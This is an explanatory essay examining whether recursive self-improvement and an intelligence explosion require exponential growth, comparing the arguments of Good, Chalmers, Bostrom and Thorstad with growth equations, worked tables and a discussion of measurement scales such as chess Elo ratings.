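# Do recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion require exponential growth in AI capability?

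## What do recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and exponential growth mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by this process. For decades, both ideas were speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that develop them, and economists and AI companies had begun to publish on the subject.

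Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. Critics reply that this scenario needs exponential or faster growth over many rounds of improvement, and that diminishing returns and bottlenecks make such growth unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions lack support, and the futurist Ramez Naam gives a more recent sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same terms for different things.

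### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

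Good described only one round of this. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, extended the argument to later rounds. Suppose that humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, the second is more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, there will be a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

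Good may have been right that an intelligence explosion would follow, but his argument does not establish it, because it leaves out how large each gain is and how long each round takes. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is a tenth better than its designer but takes twice as long to build. Improvement then never stops, but it keeps getting slower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck limits the feedback.

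### Three claims and the words for them

Three claims often travel together in this debate:

- AI helps to improve AI.
- Progress in AI therefore speeds up.
- AI capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues write that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, and that AI has long done so. For example, engineers design computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips. AI now contributes more to its own development than it used to. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

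It is less clear whether progress therefore speeds up, partly because a speed-up can happen once or continue. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes a case in which RSI makes everything happen ten times as fast. A decade of human-only progress then arrives every year, which could be dangerous, but the curve keeps the same shape. Cunningham and colleagues describe a stronger possibility they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding progress up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. This condition matters because AI companies have been rapidly adding researchers and chips, and an acceleration that depended on those additions would end when the additions stopped.

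Growth can reach infinity in finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers gives an example, which he calls a "speed explosion", and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose machine researchers run on the same computers they are improving, and need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series is complete within four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would prevent this from continuing indefinitely. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. People who use such models typically think that the curve will fit for a while and then fail, so the model is best taken as describing the period before it fails.

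Authors use "recursive self-improvement" for different points along this range. Ord applies it to anything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains quickly fizzle out or explode. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. So in the summer of 2026, RSI was already happening by Ord's definition but had not begun by Anthropic's, even though they did not disagree about the facts. In a survey of these terms, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic separates a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

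The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and defined the term for them as AI developing more advanced AI, each time faster and better than the last, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". This definition is not quite consistent, because growth is faster than exponential if each round takes less time than the one before and brings at least the same percentage gain. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way.

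"Singularity" is used even more loosely. Chalmers lists a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense (Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity). Cunningham's survey also includes the economist William Nordhaus, who uses the word for the moment when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

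Because these definitions differ, an objection to one may not apply to another. Proof that capability cannot go to infinity would refute an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but not the one that worries Chan and colleagues. The broad definitions have the advantage of not settling the dispute in advance, since they don't require full automation for RSI or infinite capability for an intelligence explosion. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that heads to infinity at a finite date.

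### The shapes of growth

Most of the mathematical discussion starts from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

*A* is some measure of AI capability (choosing the measure is a hard problem), dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent *p* describes how strongly the current level of capability affects further improvement. Economists derive it from assumptions about how research works. If *p* is 0, the current level has no effect on the speed of improvement. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles that speed, and if *p* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples it.

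If *A* starts at 1, every curve in the table has the same initial speed, *k*, whatever its exponent. Any later differences between the curves come only from the exponent.

| Growth exponent | Shape | A at time t | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to the next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | linear | 1 + kt | 999/k | 999,000/k |
| p = 0.5 | quadratic | (1 + kt/2)² | about 61/k | about 1,940/k |
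| p = 1 | exponential | e^(kt) | 6.9/k | 6.9/k |
| p = 2 | hyperbolic | 1/(1 − kt) | just under 1/k | about 0.001/k |

With *k* at 1 per year, a thousandfold gain takes 999 years on the linear curve, about 61 on the quadratic, not quite seven on the exponential and a little under one on the hyperbolic. The last column shows the differences between the curves more clearly. The second thousandfold gain takes exactly as long as the first under exponential growth, about 32 times as long under quadratic growth and a thousandth as long under hyperbolic growth. At *t* = 1/*k*, the hyperbolic formula divides by zero and *A* is infinite.

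In this equation, every exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Even for an exponent of 1.1, that date is 10/*k*. Growth is therefore exponential only when the exponent is exactly 1. Below that, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and above it, growth reaches infinity. Ord shows that this narrow boundary is partly a product of the formula. If *A* starts above 1 and the speed of improvement is *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity that grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on would behave similarly. Super-exponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, therefore includes more than singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

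The shape of a curve also does not determine how fast growth is, because *k* can differ enormously. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing exponentially at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Quadratic growth with *k* at 10 per year would take about six years. Its percentage growth rate starts at 1,000 per cent a year and falls continuously, but is still around 32 per cent when *A* reaches 1,000. The exponential curve overtakes the quadratic one after about 840 years, when both are near 18 million.

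Thorstad uses the 2 per cent figure to argue that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and adds that even doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain. Both calculations are correct, but they depend on the rates chosen. Exponential growth of tenfold a year would take only three years. So exponential growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a thousandfold gain within a few years. Proponents and critics therefore can't establish how fast growth will be just by showing whether it is exponential.

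### What counts as acceleration

Whether exponential growth accelerates depends on whether growth is measured as a percentage (relative growth) or as the amount added (absolute growth). A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year gains 10 in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. The additions get bigger while the percentage stays the same, which is why Thorstad says that exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses. Quadratic growth accelerates in the absolute sense even though its percentage rate falls.

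The claim that AI progress is accelerating can therefore be quite weak or very strong. It can mean that each year adds more than the last, which requires only an exponent above 0, or that the percentage growth rate is rising, which requires an exponent above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the second meaning, so steady exponential growth does not meet their test for self-sustaining acceleration.

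Chan and colleagues' definition falls somewhere in between. If today's trend is exponential, making years of progress on that trend in months requires the percentage growth rate to rise, but not to keep rising. A move to a much steeper exponential would be enough. Ord sketches such a path, which starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research, passes through a period of rising growth rates, and ends with a faster exponential at the speed of machines. Growth on that path is super-exponential only during the transition.

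Rapid growth of any shape usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The standard S-curve follows the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is far below *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the term approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

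Thorstad cites world population as a caution. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that proponents must show that rapid growth will persist over many orders of magnitude, not only that it is happening now. Anthropic accepts that its own exponential trends may prove to be S-curves and reports no bend so far. This is weak evidence against an S-curve, because the early part of one has no visible bend either. But a ceiling rules out an intelligence explosion only if it is low. Ord notes that a hyperbola that fits for a short time can still fit over a very large range of capability, if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

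## Do the classic arguments assume exponential growth?

Thorstad's warning about S-curves applies to anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion by extending a growth curve, but not all of the classic arguments do that. Chalmers reasons from what each AI system can build, without assuming any rate of growth over time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates exponential trends in computing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a model in which growth is faster than exponential.

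### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each prediction assumes there are no "defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

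Chalmers relies on ordinary engineering for the first two steps. People could probably emulate a brain or imitate evolution, and they could improve on most methods that worked, as they do with most software. Only the step from AI+ to AI++ involves an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ system surpasses its creator by an amount δ. If it can build another system that surpasses it by at least δ, and every successor can do the same, the sequence will eventually pass any fixed level, including AI++.

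Chalmers supports the claim about successors with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator and is the best system its creator could design. By the thesis, it can design a second system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator's best design, which is the first system itself. The same reasoning applies to every later system.

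Chalmers first introduces δ as a difference and then suggests treating it as a ratio, which makes intelligence grow geometrically: 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as he suggests it might, reaching it takes 49 generations with gains of 10 per cent each, but 990 if each gain is a fixed tenth of the starting level.

### From generations to years

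Geometric growth per generation does not imply exponential growth over time, because the induction does not specify how long a generation takes. In the table, every system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer and the first generation takes a month. The cases differ only in how long later generations take.

| Length of later generations | Time for a hundredfold gain | Growth over time |
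|---|---|---|
| Always one month | about 4 years | exponential |
| Each 10% longer than the last | about 88 years | roughly linear |
| Each twice as long as the last | about 47 trillion years | far slower than linear |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | just under 10 months | singular |

Chalmers's induction holds in every row. In the second row, each gain is 10 per cent bigger than the one before but also takes 10 per cent longer, so capability grows geometrically from one generation to the next but rises by the same amount every month.

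To estimate when AI++ will arrive, Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He infers that later steps will probably take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. He claims only that AI++ will arrive within decades. If that means three decades, 49 generations of about seven months each would fit.

Fast hardware is a reason to expect short generations, but not to expect them to keep getting shorter. A machine that always thinks a thousand times faster than a human still gives exponential growth, only steeper. Singular growth requires the generation time to keep shrinking, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Ord argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

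### How much of the thesis Chalmers needs

Taken literally, the proportionality thesis covers all possible systems at all levels of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that one might reasonably doubt this, and he weakens the thesis in several ways. It needs to hold for only one class of systems, provided that humans can build a first member of the class and each member can build the next. It also needs to hold for only one value of δ and only a limited number of generations; he suggests a hundred as an example. Over a hundred generations, gains of 10 per cent each would multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times, and gains of 4.7 per cent each would multiply it about a hundredfold.

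Chalmers also restates the argument for any ability that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, such as programming, so the argument doesn't depend on there being a single thing called intelligence. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would rise too if they are correlated closely enough with the first. The correlation can be loose, but then more generations are needed. If programming ability rose 10 per cent per generation, and a hundredfold gain in scientific reasoning required a thousandfold gain in programming, that gain would take 73 generations instead of 49.

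Even the weakened thesis is stronger than the conclusion requires. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, so that the second is 9.9 per cent. The proportionality thesis is then false in every generation, yet capability still rises a hundredfold in 65 generations and levels off only at about 17,000 times the starting point. If each gain is instead half the one before (10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on), as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show that returns diminish fast enough to stop the process early, not just that they diminish.

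Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that arise from the structure of intelligence itself. But he thinks the most likely obstacle overall is that humans or AI systems will choose not to build successors.

### Kurzweil's trends and Bostrom's model

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) relies on growth trends far more directly. He extended exponential trends in computing, estimated when machines could emulate a human brain, and predicted human-level AI by about 2030. Chalmers distrusts extrapolation from hardware because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right software. He also points to a 1996 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky has since marked the article "obsolete".

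Kurzweil uses exponential growth mainly to predict when human-level AI will arrive, while Good and Chalmers asked what such machines would do next. If hardware progress slowed, Kurzweil's predicted date would be later, but Chalmers's induction would be unaffected because it begins only once AI+ (AI beyond human level) exists.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) does contain a growth model of the explosion itself:

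rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation allows almost any shape of growth. Suppose the AI system does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic, with a growth exponent of 2.

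Bostrom chose falling recalcitrance and justified it from the history of computing. Suppose that designers apply constant effort and a system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit must halve each time. Now suppose that the system starts to contribute to its own design, and that at the starting point it contributes as much as its human designers. If *c* is the constant human effort and *I* is the system's intelligence, measured so that it equals the system's own effort, then

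dI/dt = (c + I) × I

with *I* equal to *c* at the start. Human effort alone would give exponential growth with a doubling every 18 months. With the system's help, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months. By Thorstad's account of the model, it has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, when the human designers on their own would have completed a single doubling.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a model that reaches infinity in finite time. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, an online essay that compares this model with Bostrom's, notes that Bostrom allowed for diminishing returns but thought that progress so far pointed to accelerating returns. Bostrom's case did not rest on one equation alone, because he also argued more generally that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take anywhere from minutes to years.

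### Thorstad on Bostrom

Thorstad replies that both of Bostrom's historical assumptions are wrong. He argues that effort was not constant, citing an estimate that the research effort needed to double the density of computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that intelligence did not double every 18 months, because it rises much less than in proportion to hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case growth in Bostrom's model would be slower than exponential.

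The first of these corrections weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it by about three million. A doubling at the end of the period took 18 times as much effort as one at the beginning but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit, not per doubling, so by his definition it fell, though slightly less steeply than he assumed. If transistor counts measured intelligence, the growth exponent in his model would drop from 2 to about 1.8, and intelligence would still go to infinity.

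Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends on his other claim, about how hardware relates to intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence, the effort per doubling is also the effort per unit. Recalcitrance then rose eighteenfold, and growth in the model is slower than exponential, as he says. The same history supports an explosion or rules one out, depending on the scale used for intelligence.

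Bostrom also gave reasons for low recalcitrance that do not depend on chips. The first emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve. A system might gain a lot from reading a huge library or from running on more hardware, and a single software insight might take AI most of the way to superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that emulations, data and hardware will bring improvements, but he sees no reason to think these will be large or lasting enough. He regards the single insight as a restatement of the hope that an explosion will happen. This is a fair criticism of the evidence in Bostrom's book, but it does not show that recalcitrance will be high.

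### What Thorstad means by sustained growth

Thorstad criticizes what he calls the singularity hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will cause a fundamental break in human history. He says the hypothesis requires a sustained period of exponential or even hyperbolic growth.

The classic arguments need sustained growth to produce the break in history they predict. Proponents expect humanity to end up extinct, powerless or living as computer simulations, and they typically imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or more. A short spurt of growth would not produce such machines. A reader of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, posted on an online forum, asked why more than a few days of explosive growth would be necessary. A reply in the thread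 compared acceleration that soon ends to population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break of the required kind. A few sudden leaps to superintelligence would avoid the need for sustained growth, but they would not be the gradual recursive process that Good and his successors described.

Part of this exchange is about the word "sustained", which Thorstad uses to mean growth over many orders of magnitude, not over many years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so growth could count as sustained after only a few days if the doublings were fast. The more substantial disagreement is about how large the gain has to be. The reader thought that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their future, which might happen well before machines are a thousand times more intelligent. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Cameron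 Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, similarly defends a weak version of the hypothesis alongside the strong one.

Thorstad's description fits Bostrom's model well but Chalmers's argument only partly. Chalmers's argument requires a very large gain and continued improvement over many generations, but it does not require the growth rate to rise or even stay constant. If the first generation in the table's linear case lasts a week instead of a month, the hundredfold gain takes about 20 years. That is within the decades Chalmers allows, and growth is never exponential. So an argument that exponential growth in AI capability will not last would refute many predictions of an explosion without refuting Chalmers.

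### The burden of proof

Thorstad's central argument is that the burden of proof lies with proponents of an intelligence explosion. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before one looks at the specific evidence, and he thinks the claim of sustained growth of this kind is extraordinary. Proponents therefore need many excellent reasons to expect such growth, not just a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that it is physically possible. His other reasons for doubt, including the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and the risk of bottlenecks, add to this burden, but he does not claim that they make an explosion impossible.

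A similar argument had appeared in early 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The post compared designing machines to playing chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. It acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design also brings diminishing returns, but argued that the possibility puts the burden of proof on believers in a singularity.

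Assigning the burden of proof to one side, however, does little to establish how probable an explosion is, because the starting probability depends on the comparison one chooses. Decades of accelerating progress look very unlikely compared with drug discovery or crop yields, but less unlikely compared with the whole history of technology. They also look less unlikely given that humans, as the first species able to design computers, are unlikely to be the best possible designers of them. One critic of Thorstad also asked what evidence he would accept, short of an explosion already under way. Without an answer, the standard of "many excellent reasons" is hard to apply.

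### The Turing example

By this standard, Chalmers gives little published support for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but Turing's work led to the computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important.

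Thorstad objects that this is a single, local observation. Even if a small advantage in the designer once produced a large advantage in the design, the same may not be true after many rounds of improvement. The example also comes from the 1940s, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries in computing, so sceptics can accept that the thesis held then but deny that it will continue to hold.

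He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example does not show that greater intelligence brings greater design ability. Chalmers could reply that his argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, so he can speak only of design ability. Thorstad anticipates this reply and argues that the example still fails, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements are a reason to think that his advantage in design ability was large.

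These criticisms succeed against the Turing example, which cannot support 49 generations of improvement, but they weaken the thesis less. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, a second digest of the paper, writes that the thesis would have to be true at any time for the singularity hypothesis to follow. Chalmers's weaker version requires it to hold only for long enough, in one class of systems. Thorstad has shown that Chalmers gives little reason to believe even this weaker version, but he has not shown that it is false.

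### Chalmers's reply to his commentators

In 2012, Chalmers published a reply to 26 commentaries on his original paper. The reply predates Thorstad's objection but addresses a similar one from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who called the induction unsound because a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answers that he had already ruled this out by requiring every step to be a gain of at least δ. This defends the logic of the induction, but Chalmers agrees that McDermott could still dispute whether real AI systems would keep making gains of at least δ.

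He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. He adds that the success of his arguments may depend largely on that thesis and on the "structure of intelligence space", meaning how possible designs for minds are arranged and how easily one leads to a better one. He offers no new evidence about either.

Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested to him. A "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Almost nobody would believe this. Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. He thinks defenders of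 the intelligence explosion could argue that designing AI is different. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so any real difference between the two cases has to come from facts about AI design.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument in case gains in intelligence stop. He argues that an AI that did in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years would differ from a human at least as much as a human differs from a dog, even if its individual thoughts were no better than the scientists' own.

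### The appeal to economic history

In a discussion of the *Summary* by Kruus, one commenter gave a different reply to Thorstad, questioning whether accelerating growth is extraordinary. The commenter cited a 2020 analysis by David Roodman, which suggests that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run of history. On that view, the hypothesis that the pattern will roughly continue is fairly ordinary. The commenter accepted that an economic explosion does not strictly imply an explosion in machine intelligence, but thought a very large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising if the economy did grow that way.

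In the comments on Harris's post, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI said that accelerating growth was the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading. He wrote that the fastest growth ever sustained has been exponential, meaning that its growth rate is constant. In his view, the world economy has moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, but none of them was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a series of moves from slower to faster growth sounds very much like acceleration.

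Both descriptions can be true. If growth is 0.1 per cent a year for several thousand years and then 3 per cent a year for two centuries, it is exponential within each period but accelerates over the whole. This history makes another jump in the growth rate easier to believe, but it is little evidence on whether the rate could rise repeatedly within a few years, which also matters for AI. The population curve that Thorstad cites looked hyperbolic for much of the twentieth century and then stopped doing so.

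Thorstad also objected that his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw little difference, since economists generally regard technology as the main source of long-run growth. Harris defended the distinction, arguing that AI that could do most human jobs might transform the economy without being intelligent enough to overpower humanity. Economic history is therefore better evidence against Thorstad's view that accelerating growth is extraordinary than for any particular forecast about superintelligence.

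### Roth's toy model

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth wrote a blog post on what he took to be the main argument for worrying about superintelligence early, an "exponentially-paced intelligence explosion". His wording is understandable, because he quoted a passage in which the blogger Scott Alexander called such a feedback loop exponential. Alexander described an AI that starts by making forty breakthroughs a year and becomes 10 per cent faster with each one. That growth is faster than exponential. The intervals between breakthroughs shrink geometrically, so infinitely many breakthroughs would fit into about the first hundred days, and mathematicians call growth that becomes infinite in a finite time singular.

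In Roth's model, an AI system does research at a speed proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on how much research has accumulated. If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, it grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square root of accumulated research, it grows linearly, and if it is proportional to the two-thirds power, it grows quadratically. If it rises only with the logarithm of accumulated research, it has not reached 17 after a million steps. The power is the growth exponent for accumulated research, so growth is exponential only when the power is exactly 1. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

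The mathematics is correct, but growth that is slower than exponential can still be fast. In the case with a power of two-thirds, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 27 times as long as the first system would need, at its initial speed, to double the existing stock of research. That is 27 years if the doubling would take a year, and a little over two years if it would take a month. Neither Roth's model nor Chalmers's induction specifies how long its steps take.

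When the post appeared on an AI safety forum, a reader replied that few people in the field expected exponential growth and that they more often expected growth faster than exponential. In Roth's exponential case, each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence, which he treated as having no diminishing returns. The reader questioned this, arguing that a clever computing trick often makes a program 10 per cent more efficient, however efficient it already is, so the same effort could just as naturally bring the same percentage gain. Roth agreed that this made strong feedback more plausible and said he had not thought of it. Measured in percentages, returns in his exponential case do diminish, because a fixed addition is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

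## On what scale is AI capability growing exponentially?

Roth and his reader disagreed about whether a unit of research adds a fixed amount of intelligence or a fixed percentage. The answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, which neither had specified. The same machines' intelligence can grow exponentially on one scale and linearly on another.

Suppose a measure of capability, *A*, doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 each year, from 0 to 4. The same progress is exponential when measured by *A* and linear when measured by its logarithm. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the growth exponent *p* is 1 for *A* and 0 if its logarithm takes the place of *A*.

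Milder changes of scale have less effect. Squaring *A* gives 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, which still grows exponentially, but faster. In general, if the growth exponent is *p* when capability is *A*, it is 1 + (p − 1)/m when capability is *A* raised to a positive power *m*. Raising *A* to a power can therefore move the exponent closer to 1 or further away, but never across it. Turning exponential growth into linear growth takes a stronger change, such as a logarithm, so whether capability is growing exponentially depends largely on whether there is a good reason to prefer a scale to its logarithm.

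### Chess ratings

Chess shows the problem most clearly because it has a precise measure of ability, based on the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 at odds of 3 to 1. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength. It is usually scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win.

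Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. Progress was linear in Elo, but a program's odds against a fixed opponent rose exponentially, by about 24 per cent a year, doubling every 3.2 years. Over the 62 years, the odds rose by a factor of about 670,000. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

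It is not obvious whether Elo ratings or the playing strengths they imply are the better description of chess ability. Strength, in this sense, increases tenfold for every 400 rating points. In July 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, while the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Stockfish was therefore 23 per cent better by rating and 46 times better by strength. The 23 per cent is meaningless because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would cut it to 17 per cent without changing the predicted result of any game. The factor of 46 is meaningful, but only as a measure of success at winning chess games.

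### The intelligence explosion on a logarithmic scale

Chalmers wrote that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The sequence with gains of 10 per cent per generation reaches a hundred times human intelligence in 49 generations. The same systems can be scored on a logarithmic scale that keeps the first two scores, 1 and 1.1, and makes the next two 1.2 and 1.3. The gains on this scale are 10, 9.1 and 8.3 per cent, so the proportionality thesis is false on this scale. The 49th generation scores only 5.9, and a score of 100 takes 990 generations. Predictions that a score of 100 will take 49 generations or 990 can therefore describe the same systems, scored on different scales.

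Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, then a hundredfold gain on the chosen measure has to be something people would reasonably call superintelligence. Proponents then can't establish the proportionality thesis on one scale and take "a hundred times human" from another. But the argument now depends on intuitions about quantities of intelligence, which are much weaker than intuitions about which of two systems is more intelligent. It needs quantities because the proportionality thesis compares ratios, which a ranking doesn't provide. The thesis still holds if we square the measure or take its square root, since equal ratios remain equal, but not if we take its logarithm.

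### Computing power and performance

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware, meaning much less than in proportion to it. He says exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. Of his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, this one depends most on the choice of scale.

His main evidence is the study by Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess and four other tasks. The computing power applied to them grew by 38 to 145 per cent a year, depending on the task.

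| Task | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Limit of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | none |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | none |
| Protein folding | match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 100 |
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33°F | 0 |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling | +43 percentage points | 100 per cent |

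Three of the five measures could not grow exponentially for long, however good the systems became, because a perfect score on them is finite. The best protein-folding system in the data, AlphaFold2, already scored about 92 out of 100. Three-day forecasts in 2017 were off by 3.0°F on average, and if the trend continued, the error would reach zero after about nine more tenfold increases in computing power. Linear growth on these measures therefore does not show that intelligence is lagging behind.

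Some of the results also rest on little data. The protein-folding result comes from five models, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing power had been used. The oil result comes from BP alone, after the researchers dropped two other companies for lack of data and a third because its figures looked unreliable. It also leaves out the decline in BP's success rate, which fell by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power as the easy sites ran out.

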